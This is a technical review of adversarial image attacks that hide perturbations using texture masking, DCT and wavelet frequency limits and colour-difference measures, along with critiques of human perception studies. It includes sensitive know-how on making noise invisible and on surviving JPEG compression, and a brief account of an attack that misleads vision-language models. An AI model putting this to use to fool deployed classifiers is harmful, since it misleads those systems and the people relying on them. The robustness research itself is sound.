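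A second attack named *GreedyFool*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, adds brightness and colour to Luo's measure of visibility. It is the one that includes the comparison of 3-by-3-pixel patches. It uses the Chou-Li curve to estimate how large a change looks, divides the result by the 3-by-3 standard deviation, and then weights green at 59%, red at 30% and blue at 11%. The attack succeeded on every image in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it had no limit on the changes it could make, so it could keep adding them until the network misclassified the image.

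### Choosing the place as well as the size

An adversarial patch confines the attack to one small area of the picture, usually with no limit on how far pixels can change. Most patches look like bright stickers. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) combines the earlier texture rules to make a patch that blends in.

Their program first calculates where to put the patch. For every possible position, it adds up how much the network relies on each pixel, multiplied by how well the texture there can hide a change. Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions behind a network's decision, measures the reliance. The σ-map measures the texture, again using the square root of the smaller deviation. The product balances the two measures. For example, a patch on the dog in a photograph might need only small changes, while one on the grass behind it could hide larger ones.

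The program then adjusts the patch step by step. It averages the gradient over the three colour channels and multiplies it by σ and by each channel's current value, so that pixels get brighter or darker with little change in hue. The loss also includes Luo's penalty, calculated with the σ-map in place of the 3-by-3 deviation. The program sets no norm limit.

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a patch of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of the picture. The attack made four networks classify the images as a toaster 99.1% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Inside the patch area, SSIM was 0.90 to 0.98 and LPIPS was 0.06 to 0.23, compared with about 0.8 and 0.19 to 0.32 for an ordinary PGD patch with a limit of 16 levels. When the patch covered only 2% of the picture, the attack's success rate was 72.2%.

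When Dutta and Zhang replaced their update rule with Adam, a common optimiser, the attack succeeded slightly more often but became much easier to see. They conclude that most of the invisibility comes from the update rule. The rule controls both hue and texture, so we can't tell from this test which matters more. They also acknowledge that the rule treats each pixel separately, so single pixels can end up much brighter or darker than their neighbours.

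*Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) adds noise to photographs to disrupt deepfake software. It concentrates the noise in textured regions that Grad-CAM also identifies as important to a classifier.

Uneven noise is hidden only if the larger changes are in places where people overlook them. Some recent attacks have no rule for texture, such as *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), which moves noise to the pixels that matter most to the network, regardless of how visible the changes are there. On ImageNet, this raised the success rate from 24.0% to 40.8%, with the most important tenth of the picture receiving 21% of the noise instead of 10%. The average change per pixel was no larger than in the attacks it was compared with, but LPIPS and SSIM generally got worse.

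*VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on street scenes, both with a limit of 8 levels. The first changed 99.3% of the pixels and the second changed 61.3%, but the first had 7.7 times the LPIPS. *VeilLens* attributes the difference in LPIPS to the number of pixels changed. That number differs by a factor of only 1.6, so the size and pattern of the changes probably matter too. The attacks also ran for different numbers of steps, one for 100 and the other for 20.

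*VIP* (2025), an attack on models that process both images and text, uses no fixed limit. Its images scored higher for quality than images made with an L-infinity limit of 0.2, or 51 levels. *VIP* attributes this to the way texture affects visibility and suggests that each region needs its own budget. That suggestion agrees with the masking experiments, but the higher scores are only weak evidence for it because a limit of 51 levels is so loose.

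### What the texture rules leave out

A limit on each pixel does not control how neighbouring pixels change together. With a limit of 3 levels on a wall, an attack can alternately brighten and darken blocks of 10 pixels, which makes stripes of 3 cpd at 60 pixels per degree. It can also alternate single pixels, which makes stripes of 30 cpd. Both patterns are within the limit, but the coarse one is close to the peak of the eye's sensitivity and the fine one is almost impossible to see. Of the methods above, only the smoothing attack controls the scale of the noise, and it tends to produce coarse patterns on smooth surfaces.

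The rules also measure texture in pixels, so the visual angle they cover depends on how the image is displayed. At 60 screen pixels per degree, a 3-by-3 window covers 0.05 degrees of a photograph at its original size. On a CIFAR-10 image enlarged eight times, it covers 0.4 degrees. The program sets the same limits in both cases, although the viewer sees the texture and noise at very different scales.

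| Attack | What it takes from vision science | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Contrast masking, as a linear rule | Frequency, orientation, colour, display |
| Croce and Hein | Contrast masking with an exponent of 0.5; weak masking at horizontal and vertical edges; limited colour change | Frequency, diagonal edges, display |
| Göpfert and colleagues | Masking by disorderly texture | Strength of the texture, frequency, orientation, colour, display |
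| *Smooth Adversarial Examples* | Visibility of grain on smooth surfaces; masking by texture and edges | The eye's peak sensitivity to medium scales, separate colour thresholds, display |
| *AdvJND* | Luminance and texture masking, as relative values only | Actual thresholds, frequency, differences between colour channels, display |
| PS Attack | A JND for each pixel | Frequency of the added noise, display |
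| *IAP* | The σ-map, Luo's cost and limited colour change | Frequency, diagonal edges, contrast with neighbouring pixels, display |

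## How do attacks use the eye's weaker sensitivity to fine detail and colour?

Limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't control how coarse the noise is. Some attacks therefore limit how much patterns of pixels can change, and others shift the changes to colours that people distinguish poorly.

### A limit for each pattern

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, set limits on the noise with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT describes a block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. At 60 pixels per degree, the coarsest striped patterns have a spatial frequency of 3.75 cycles per degree (cpd), close to the peak of the eye's sensitivity, and the finest have 26 cpd.

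The attack works in five steps:

1. It converts each block of the picture to DCT coefficients.
2. It calculates a visibility threshold for each coefficient by multiplying a factor for the eye's sensitivity to that frequency by a factor for masking in the block.
3. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each pixel and converts it to a gradient for each coefficient.
4. It changes each coefficient in proportion to its gradient times its threshold.
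5. It converts the coefficients back to pixels and checks the network's answer. If the answer is still correct, it repeats steps 3 to 5, up to ten times in all.

Wang and colleagues define the goal as keeping the change to every coefficient within its threshold, but step 4 doesn't enforce this. The threshold only scales the update, so a coefficient with a steep gradient can change by far more than its threshold. They also tested a version with an ordinary JND map, in which a pixel can change by up to 2.35 times its estimated threshold.

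They designed the noise on Inception v3 and tested it on six other networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten volunteers saw each attacked picture with the clean one for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). The strengths were chosen to give similar average success rates:

| Attack | Uniform limit of 14 levels | JND map | DCT thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
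| Single step | 27.8%, rated 1.79 | 27.8%, rated 2.88 | 29.8%, rated 3.79 |
| Iterated with momentum | 38.6%, rated 2.12 | 38.8%, rated 3.17 | 39.5%, rated 3.80 |
| Iterated with randomly transformed inputs | 49.5%, rated 2.15 | 50.3%, rated 3.15 | 50.5%, rated 3.58 |

The DCT version looked best each time, and its improvement over the JND map suggests that controlling the grain of the noise helps. But all three averages are below 4, the rating for slight distortion, so the volunteers often noticed the noise.

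### One pattern for every picture

A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Because the pattern doesn't depend on the picture, it can't put larger changes in textured regions, but it can still favour fine detail. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, trained a network to produce such a pattern as DCT coefficients between −1 and 1. Their program multiplies each coefficient by the threshold for its frequency, converts the result to pixels and adds it to a batch of training pictures. It then adjusts the network so that the classifier makes more errors.

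The thresholds come from a compression model that includes the display's luminance and the viewing distance. Deng and Karam then multiply them by

λ(f) = λ_low · (1 − S) + λ_high · S, with S = 1 / (1 + e^−(f − f_c))

where f is the spatial frequency and f_c is the cut-off between low and high frequencies. Well below the cut-off the multiplier is close to λ_low, and well above it the multiplier is close to λ_high. They let fine patterns exceed their thresholds because this made the attack stronger without making the noise much more visible.

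They tested the method on 24 texture classifiers, made by training four kinds of network on six sets of pictures. It changed the classifier's answer for 85.6% of pictures on average, compared with 84.1% for a similar attack with a uniform limit of 10 levels. The noise looked much fainter in their example pictures, but they didn't have a panel of observers judge it.

Pictures of texture are a hard test for this approach because fine noise has less of an advantage there than on the uniform backgrounds to which the thresholds apply.

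### Penalising coarse changes

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, used a penalty instead of thresholds. Their attack, SSAH, pushes the network's internal description of a picture away from the original and towards that of a very different picture. At the same time, it minimises

D = Σ |φ(x) − φ(x′)|

where x is the original, x′ is the attacked picture, and φ removes fine detail with a wavelet transform. With the Haar wavelet they used, φ replaces every 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. Brightening two pixels in a block and darkening the other two by the same amount therefore costs nothing.

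The effect on visibility can be estimated from the earlier example of random noise of 8 levels on mid-grey at 60 pixels per degree. Subtracting the average of each 2-by-2 block changes its RMS contrast as follows:

| Spatial frequency | Original noise | Without block averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 cpd | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 4–8 cpd | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 8–16 cpd | 5.5% | 3.3% |

After the earlier correction for orientation, the noise below 8 cpd would be too faint to see on a plain surface, but some between 8 and 16 cpd might remain visible.

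On ImageNet, adding the penalty reduced low-frequency distortion from 1.05 to 0.06 and total distortion from 2.34 to 1.81, while the success rate fell only from 98.6% to 98.0%. Values for other attacks in the same comparison are larger than a limit of 8 levels allows, so these figures are probably squared norms. If so, the share of the noise's energy in the block averages fell from 45% to 3%, compared with 25% for white noise.

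An attack can therefore fool the network using almost only fine detail. But the RMS change was only about one level, which would be hard to see in most places even without the penalty. The result doesn't show how much larger fine noise could get before people noticed it.

How well the penalty hides the noise also depends on how people view the picture. SSAH was also tested on CIFAR-10. When a CIFAR-10 image is shown at eight times its original width and height, a 2-by-2 block covers 16 by 16 screen pixels, so the detail that SSAH can change freely is close to the scale that people see best.

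### Fine noise is easy to remove

Shrinking a picture to half its width by averaging 2-by-2 blocks removes exactly the changes that SSAH doesn't penalise. If the energy estimate is right, only about 3% of the noise's energy would remain. Luo, Lin and colleagues found that the attack survived a reduction in the number of brightness levels, but that reduction doesn't change the picture's size.

JPEG also removes fine noise more readily than coarse noise because it rounds each DCT coefficient to a multiple of a step size, and the steps are larger for fine patterns. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, rounding removes the finest checkerboard pattern from a plain surface if the pattern's amplitude is below about 6 levels, but it removes the coarsest stripes only below about half a level. JPEG therefore tends to discard the patterns that an attacker can hide most easily.

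Shamsabadi (2020) notes in *ColorFool Semantic Adversarial Colorization* that norm-limited perturbations often contain fine noise (high spatial frequencies) that defences can detect.

Compression doesn't defeat every attack, because the result also depends on how far the attack has pushed the network past the point of error. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combined ten existing attacks. At each of three stages, their program runs all ten on the picture and averages the results with learned weights. The weights minimise

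1.3 · p + (1 − SSIM)

where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. The loss keeps rewarding a lower p after the network has made a mistake, whereas their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack has no reason to go further.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner and DASH attacks both succeeded on 99.8% of images before JPEG compression. After compression, Carlini-Wagner's success rate fell to 67.7%, while DASH's stayed at 99.8%. The Carlini-Wagner images had a slightly better SSIM, 0.954 compared with 0.932 for DASH.

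DASH uses only the SSIM term and sets no limit on spatial frequency or colour, so its images could still contain visible mottling. Nafi and colleagues write that perceptual attacks such as SSAH and the colour-based PerC-AL often underperform, but their main comparison includes neither attack.

Some evidence suggests that fine noise also works on systems outside the laboratory. SSAH, using noise designed on a different network and limited to 8 levels, fooled image classifiers from Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft on 38%, 37% and 19% of pictures. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled them on 22%, 28% and 14%.

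### Do robust networks ignore fine noise?

Adversarially trained networks respond mainly to low frequencies, so fine noise should be less effective against them. Consistent with this, SSAH fooled an ordinary network on nearly every image but lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only from 84.9% to 78.7%. But the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered that network's accuracy even less, to 81.2%, so the fineness of the noise can't fully explain SSAH's small effect.

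The DCT attacks gave the opposite result. In Wang and colleagues' test with randomly transformed inputs, DCT thresholds reduced the average attack success rate on ordinary networks from 67% to 55%, but raised it on adversarially trained networks from 32% to 46%. Deng and Karam's universal noise also worked better than the uniform version on networks trained to resist such attacks, cutting average accuracy from 71.9% to 44.0%, compared with 50.9% for the uniform version.

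These networks may have learned to resist the kind of noise they saw in training, and noise with a different spectrum may have been unfamiliar. The DCT attacks may also have kept much of the coarse noise, since neither attack strictly enforces visibility thresholds.

### Measuring a change as a colour difference

In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) show the advantage of colour with a bright green patch (red 15, green 240, blue 15). They add random noise of up to 15 levels to one channel. The noise is visible in the green channel but invisible in the blue.

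Luminance explains most of the difference. Raising green from 240 to 255 makes the patch about 15% more luminous, while raising blue from 15 to 30 adds only 0.1%. The blue change adds unusually little here because the blue channel is nearly dark. On mid-grey, a 15-level increase adds 20% to the luminance in green and 2% in blue.

Zhao and colleagues measure changes with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours:

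ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H)]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The weights S_L, S_C, S_H and R_T come from large studies of human colour perception. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a colour difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Optimising the formula takes a lot of computation, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses an older, simpler colour distance.

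The faster attack, PerC-AL, alternates between two kinds of step. While the network's answer is correct, the attack changes the picture to make an error more likely. Once the network gets it wrong, the attack reduces the colour difference from the original until the answer is correct again. After many repetitions, it keeps the successful picture with the smallest total colour difference.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Each attack had to make Inception v3 choose a particular wrong class, and all four succeeded on every photograph. DDN searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, and PerC-C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack with the colour difference in place of the L2 norm. The last column divides the total colour difference by 299 to give an RMS value per pixel.

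| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change | RMS colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 levels | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 levels | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 levels | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 levels | 0.19 |

PerC-AL halved the colour difference while doubling the largest change. But all four values are far below 1, so the noise from the ordinary attacks may already have been hard to see. Colour matters more when the attack must make the network very confident in its mistake. At the highest confidence setting, the RMS difference rose to 0.81 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.39 for PerC-AL. Individual spots can still have a much larger difference than the average.

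CIEDE2000 compares two colours without considering the size of the coloured area. A reddish speck one pixel wide has the same ΔE as a pixel in a broad reddish stain, although the stain is much easier to see. A comparison by Luo, Lin and colleagues shows how little the colour and frequency measures have in common:

| Attack | Low-frequency distortion | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 153 |
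| PerC-AL | 1.59 | 91 |
| SSAH | 0.06 | 124 |

PerC-AL produces the smallest colour difference but the most low-frequency distortion, while SSAH produces the least low-frequency distortion. Each attack does best on the measure it was built to minimise, so neither measure is enough to determine which noise people would see less.

Researchers judged most of these attacks from scores and example pictures. *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition* (Park, Yeon and colleagues, 2025) tested a colour attack on people and reported an 82.68% success rate in deceiving them.

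### Blue noise on grey gravel

LPCAA, a 2025 attack that constrains luminance, favours the blue channel. Blue contributes only about 7% of a grey pixel's luminance. Changing it by 8 levels in either direction on mid-grey therefore produces a luminance contrast of about 1%, compared with 13% when all three channels change together.

If the network is equally sensitive to all three colour channels, an attacker who changes only blue has to change it three times as much to raise the loss by the same amount. A change of 24 levels in blue has a luminance contrast of about 3%, still less than a quarter of the original 13%. But the colour change is larger and is likely to be visible if the noise forms broad patches.

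On grey gravel, an attacker who moves the change from brightness into colour also loses most of the masking. Colour changes should be more useful on smooth, strongly coloured surfaces, where no texture hides a change in brightness. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that their method helps most in smooth, saturated regions and performs poorly on smooth surfaces with little colour, such as a grey sky.

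Zhao and colleagues tried combining colour with texture by multiplying each pixel's ΔE by 1 − σ, where σ is the local standard deviation rescaled from 0 to 1. This moved the noise out of smooth regions and into texture. But the factor reduces the penalty for changes in lightness, colourfulness and hue equally. Relaxing only the lightness penalty would be safer on grey gravel.

### When constant brightness looked worse

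Ho and Wookey tried to hide noise by changing colour while keeping brightness constant. They took the perturbation from a single-step sign attack, converted it to a colour system that separates brightness (luma) from colour (chroma), and set the brightness change to zero. The attack then generally failed to fool the network.

They suspected that the conversion scrambled the perturbation, as a hash function would. A simpler explanation is that the conversion removed too much of it. If red, green and blue all increase by the same amount, only brightness changes, so setting the brightness change to zero removes the entire perturbation.

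Next, they changed only pixels where at least one channel increased and another decreased. This produced "rainbow snow" that looked worse than the ordinary attack. The rule doesn't keep brightness constant, because the three channels contribute unequally to brightness. For changes of 8 levels on mid-grey, the luminance contrast is still between 6% and 12%, depending on which channel changes in the opposite direction to the other two. The pictures therefore had both brightness noise and strong colour noise.

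Ho and Wookey then reversed the rule and changed only pixels where all three channels moved in the same direction, which kept the noise closer to the picture's own colours. They also excluded smooth regions. Some pictures looked better than with the ordinary attack, but those with little texture looked worse, because the few remaining pixels had to change more.

They tested 100 CIFAR-10 images and judged the results themselves. The small images may also have made colour noise look especially bad, because enlarging them eightfold makes even single-pixel speckle coarse enough for colour vision to detect.

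## Do people miss masked noise at larger norms?

Researchers have judged most texture-based attacks by image scores or by looking at a few examples. Göpfert and colleagues tested whether 35 people could see the difference between an ordinary attack and one confined to textured regions.

### Thirty-five viewers and 240 pairs

The study used four photographs from each of 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each of the 80 photographs was paired with an exact copy, a version altered by an ordinary iterated sign attack, and a version altered by the entropy-based attack. Every participant saw all 240 pairs in random order. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and the participant then clicked "Identical" or "Different", with no time limit.

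When the two pictures were identical, participants almost always said so. On average, they called the ordinary attack's pictures identical less than half the time and the masked attack's pictures identical more than half the time. The two averages were about 2.29 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), a huge effect by the usual rules of thumb.

Cohen's d gives the gap in standard deviations across participants, not in percentage points. Göpfert and colleagues show the percentages in a box plot without listing the averages, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. The tests against 50% imply that the ordinary attack's average was about 1.5 standard deviations below 50% and the masked attack's about 0.8 above it. The resulting gap of 2.3 agrees with the published effect size. The test against truly identical pairs limits how large the standard deviation can be. If nearly everyone scored close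 to 100% on those pairs, the masked attack's average was at most slightly above 60%. If it was 60%, the ordinary attack's average was about 31%.

In Göpfert and colleagues' fifth test, participants called the masked pairs identical far less often than the truly identical pairs (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶). By the estimate above, they noticed a difference in roughly 40% of the masked pairs. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the masked images "are not perceived as differing from their respective originals".

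The conclusion may come from the third test, where the masked attack's average was above 50%. But 50% is the score expected from random guessing, and people who couldn't see the noise wouldn't guess randomly. They would answer "Identical" almost every time, as they would for an identical pair.

The study does show that masked noise was much harder to see than ordinary noise, and the random choice of photographs makes it unlikely that the researchers picked favorable examples. One weakness is that each participant saw the same photograph in all three conditions. Someone who had just spotted strong patterns in a sky might have judged the masked version less strictly or known better where to look.

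### Were the norms equal?

Göpfert and colleagues matched the two attacks by confidence rather than by norm, running each until the network assigned 99% confidence to the wrong class. They write that masked attacks are hard to see "even when their magnitude is considerable", but they give no figure for that magnitude and report no norms for the 80 photographs.

The masked attack probably made larger changes to individual pixels, because an attack that changes fewer pixels usually needs more steps. The other norms could have been larger or smaller. Their earlier trial with random strength maps on one picture illustrates this. The table assumes that a full-strength step was one level, as in the main experiment.

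| Average strength of the map | Steps needed | Upper limit on any pixel's change | Upper limit on the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 14 | 14 levels | 6.0 levels |
| 14% | 17 | 17 levels | 2.4 levels |
| 4% | 86 | 86 levels | 3.4 levels |

From the first row to the last, the limit on the largest change rises sixfold while the limit on the average change falls by almost half. The masked attack may also have had a larger L-infinity norm than the ordinary one but a smaller total change.

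The experiment shows that an attacker who needs a certain level of confidence from the network can get it with less visible noise by staying in textured regions. It doesn't show that people miss masked noise when its norm is larger, and it doesn't separate the effect of texture from the effect of changing fewer pixels. Confining the attack to random regions made the noise more obvious, which suggests that texture matters, but the researchers judged visibility by eye.

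### What the Wisconsin study measured

The arrow-key study by Sen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin did measure how large a change could get before people noticed it.

The participants were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and took 33 minutes on average. Sen and colleagues included four extra trials to check participants' attention, in which a photograph stayed clean until step 20 and then suddenly became very noisy. They analyzed only the people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four trials, which excluded 26 of the 68 participants.

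Each of three photographs had ten perturbations. Two came from attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD). The other eight each changed a chosen set of channels by equal amounts. These sets ranged from a single red channel to all 268,203 channels in the picture, and included scattered dots, central rectangles and the animal's eyes.

For each measure, Sen and colleagues took the values at which the ten perturbations became noticeable and divided the largest by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. These are the ratios based on the median participant:

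| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| L3 norm (like L2, but with cubes) | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| L-infinity norm | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance (shift in the histogram of pixel values) | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Change in a network's responses (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

None of the measures comes close to 1. The L-infinity and L3 norms do best, but even they vary by a factor of more than ten.

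Much of the apparent gap between SSIM and the L2 norm here comes from SSIM's scale. Doubling a faint perturbation doubles its L2 norm but roughly quadruples 1 − SSIM. Taking the square root of 1 − SSIM makes the two grow at a similar rate and gives SSIM ratios of about 167, 239 and 109. With this correction, SSIM did somewhat worse than L2 on all three photographs, rather than hundreds of times worse.

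Most of the variation probably comes from how large an area was changed. About half the participants never noticed the change to a single red channel, even at 128 levels, and the table leaves out those trials. Counting them would lower the L2 and L3 ratios, because the single-channel change has the smallest value on both norms, but it could raise the L-infinity ratio.

Two perturbations of the macaw covered the whole picture, which makes them fairer to compare. One was PGD noise, and the other faded the picture by brightening all dark channels and darkening all bright ones by the same amount. The median participant noticed the PGD noise at an L2 norm of 1,049, an RMS change of about 2 levels, but noticed the fading only at 4,402, or about 8.5 levels. People could therefore miss a change about four times as large when it had a different pattern.

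The controls may account for some of that difference. Each key press added one level of fading but only about a quarter of a level of PGD noise, and the median participant stopped after about eight presses in both cases. But participants didn't always stop near eight, since a small rectangle on the cat took 35 presses.

No perturbation in the study followed the photograph's texture, so the results don't show how much masking contributes. The cat's fur may have helped hide the rectangle, but the rectangle's small size may have helped too.

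### Two recent tests at fixed budgets

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could see the noise from M-Attack-V2, an attack that makes models that process images and text describe one picture as if it were another. At a budget of 16 levels, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

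Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, studied noise that protects photographs of faces by making an image generator trained on them produce distorted pictures of the person. Twenty-six volunteers saw 30 side-by-side pairs of original and protected photographs at each of three noise budgets. They had to say which photograph was perturbed, or that both were the same.

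| Budget | M-Attack-V2 pictures labelled "perturbed" | Clean pictures labelled "perturbed" | Protected face correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | not tested | not tested | 35% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 88.3% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that participants judged 58% of the attacked pictures clean at 16 levels, although they knew to look for perturbations. But participants were reluctant to call any picture perturbed, since they flagged only 2% of the clean ones, and viewers this cautious will judge some pictures clean even when the noise is visible.

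Signal detection theory separates caution from sensitivity. It assumes that a viewer forms an uncertain impression of each picture and answers "perturbed" if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of attacked pictures flagged, F is the share of clean pictures flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For M-Attack-V2, d′ is 1.85 at 16 levels and 0.88 at 8 levels. If viewers with that sensitivity had to pick the attacked picture out of one attacked and one clean picture, they would be right about 90% and 73% of the time. These are rough figures, because they come from averages over people and pictures, but they show that "58% passed" is very different from "people couldn't see it".

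The face study has the opposite problem, because every pair contained a difference. Xu and colleagues argue that the noise was invisible at 4 levels because viewers scored 35%, which matches random guessing among three answers. But "both the same", the natural answer for someone who sees no difference, was always wrong, so a viewer who saw nothing and always gave that answer would score 0%. A score of 35% could come from guessing, or from people who saw the noise in about a third of the pairs and answered "same" for the rest. Xu and colleagues don't report how often people chose the wrong picture, which we would need to know to distinguish these explanations.

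Neither test isolates masking, because both attacks used the same limit for every pixel, with no map to move noise into textured regions. The tests are still a useful baseline because they show that people often notice ordinary noise at 8 and 16 levels when they know to look for it.

### How the viewing task changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues ran a second test on M-Attack-V2 at 16 levels, and the rate changed from 42% to 32%. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed.

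| Attack, limit of 16 levels | RMS change | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 levels | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 levels | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 levels | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 levels | 30% |

Since everyone had to select half the pictures, the four rates must average 50%. M-Attack-V2's 32% therefore depends on how bad the other attacks looked. Against three fainter attacks, the same pictures could have scored above 50%. The table is better evidence of how the attacks rank against each other. SSA-CWA had a slightly larger RMS change than AnyAttack, yet people selected it much less often, so the pattern of the noise must matter too.

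Whether viewers have a clean copy to compare against matters even more. Without one, they may take the noise for part of the scene. With both versions side by side, they can compare the same detail in each, but they have to remember it as their eyes move between them. If the two versions alternate in the same place, viewers don't have to remember the detail, because every changed pixel flickers. A blank screen between the versions makes this flicker much less useful as a cue.

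The Wisconsin study used something close to flipping between images. Each key press replaced the picture with a slightly stronger or weaker version, and participants could go all the way back to the original. Someone scrolling past an attacked photograph online can't make that comparison. Sen and colleagues list the use of comparison as a limitation, because a real inspector may never see the original.

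Viewing time also affects the comparison between masked and ordinary noise. Five seconds is long enough to notice patterns in a large sky but may not be enough to compare two patches of foliage leaf by leaf. With unlimited time, people would probably find more of the masked noise, which could shrink the gap in Göpfert and colleagues' study. Zooming in would also help, because it makes fine grain coarser at the eye.

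Training should also raise detection rates. Göpfert and colleagues note that people learn to recognise the patterns typical of a particular network after a few examples. Their participants saw 160 attacked pictures, all made with the same network, so they had many chances to learn. Showing someone a single attacked picture without warning is a much weaker test of invisibility.

The other pictures in a session can change how people judge clean ones. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each participant saw clean pictures mixed with pictures from one of six attacks, which recolour or regenerate parts of a picture instead of adding noise within a norm. Clean pictures averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 when mixed with four of the attacks, but 0.59 when mixed with the attack that was hardest to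 spot. Convincing fakes made people doubt real photographs, so a detection rate means little without knowing how often people in the same session called clean pictures modified.

Fazlija and colleagues also explain how to test a claim of invisibility. A nonsignificant result in an ordinary test doesn't prove that people see no difference, because the study may be too small to detect one. The researchers therefore set a margin of 0.2 points on their scale in advance and require evidence that the average ratings of attacked and clean pictures differ by less than that. None of the six attacks passed. Even the best one averaged −0.52, 1.1 points below the clean pictures in the same session.

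Fazlija and colleagues required participants to read five colour-vision plates, because someone with a colour deficiency could miss a colour change that most people see. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people invited failed this check, although all of them had reported normal colour vision. Some probably weren't paying attention. Online studies can't control participants' screens, and Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that resolution varied.

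### The experiment that is still missing

To test whether people miss masked noise at larger norms, researchers would need to vary only where the noise goes. They could take one photograph and the signs of one attack's gradient, and use a masking map to set how much each pixel changes. For comparison, they would shift the map horizontally or vertically by a random distance, wrapping it around at the edges, and apply it to the same signs. The large changes would then fall in places unrelated to the texture.

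Both versions would change pixels by the same set of amounts, so their L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms would be equal unless some pixels were too close to black or white to change by the full amount. Sliding the map would also keep its patches intact, whereas shuffling its pixels would change the grain of the noise.

On each trial, an observer would see the clean photograph and one of the two altered versions and have to pick the altered one. Adjusting the noise level based on the observer's answers, as Legge and Foley did, would give a threshold for each version. The ratio of the two thresholds would show how much masking helps hide the noise.

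The earlier estimates predict a large ratio. Suppose the threshold is 3 levels on sky and 22 on gravel, and the map follows these values exactly. With the map in place, the noise stays hidden up to those levels. After the map has moved, some of the largest changes fall on the sky, where people notice them as soon as they reach 3 levels. The correctly placed noise would then have a threshold about seven times that of the moved noise in every norm. A more cautious map that allows 3 levels on sky and 12 on gravel would give a ratio of about four. A result close to 1 would mean that the map doesn't match the places where people overlook noise.

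The closest existing test is Wu and colleagues' comparison of five JND models, but it used random noise on a single picture, and the viewers rated image quality instead of trying to detect the noise.

A full experiment would need many photographs, including some with little texture, and a calibrated screen at a fixed distance. It should include a version of the noise with random signs instead of the attack's, to check whether adversarial noise is easier to see than random noise in the same places. Observers should also do a second task in which the clean picture shows a different scene, because masking may be stronger when they can't compare the same texture twice.

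To support a claim that noise at a fixed norm is invisible, researchers would also need enough answers to rule out a small advantage over guessing. Xu and colleagues collected 780 answers at each budget. With that many independent answers, a score of 50% would rule out a true rate above about 54%. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so a study would need more than 780 to rule out the same rate.

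## What does hiding noise cost the attacker, and should robustness tests allow for it?

An attacker who wants to hide noise can make only faint changes on smooth surfaces. If those aren't enough to fool the network, the attacker has to make the remaining changes in textured areas, and some pictures have little texture.

By the earlier rough estimate, noise stays hidden up to about 3 levels on sky and 22 on gravel. If the network is equally sensitive in both regions, the amount of gravel an attacker needs depends on how hard the network is to fool:

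| Uniform change that would fool the network | Share of gravel needed to hide an equally strong attack |
|---|---|
| 3 levels or less | none |
| 4 levels | 5% |
| 8 levels | 26% |
| 16 levels | 68% |

Undefended networks often fail when pixels change by about one level, which is hard to see even in a sky, so the attacker gives up almost nothing by hiding the noise. The attacker gives up more when the network is robust or when the attack must make it very confident in the wrong answer.

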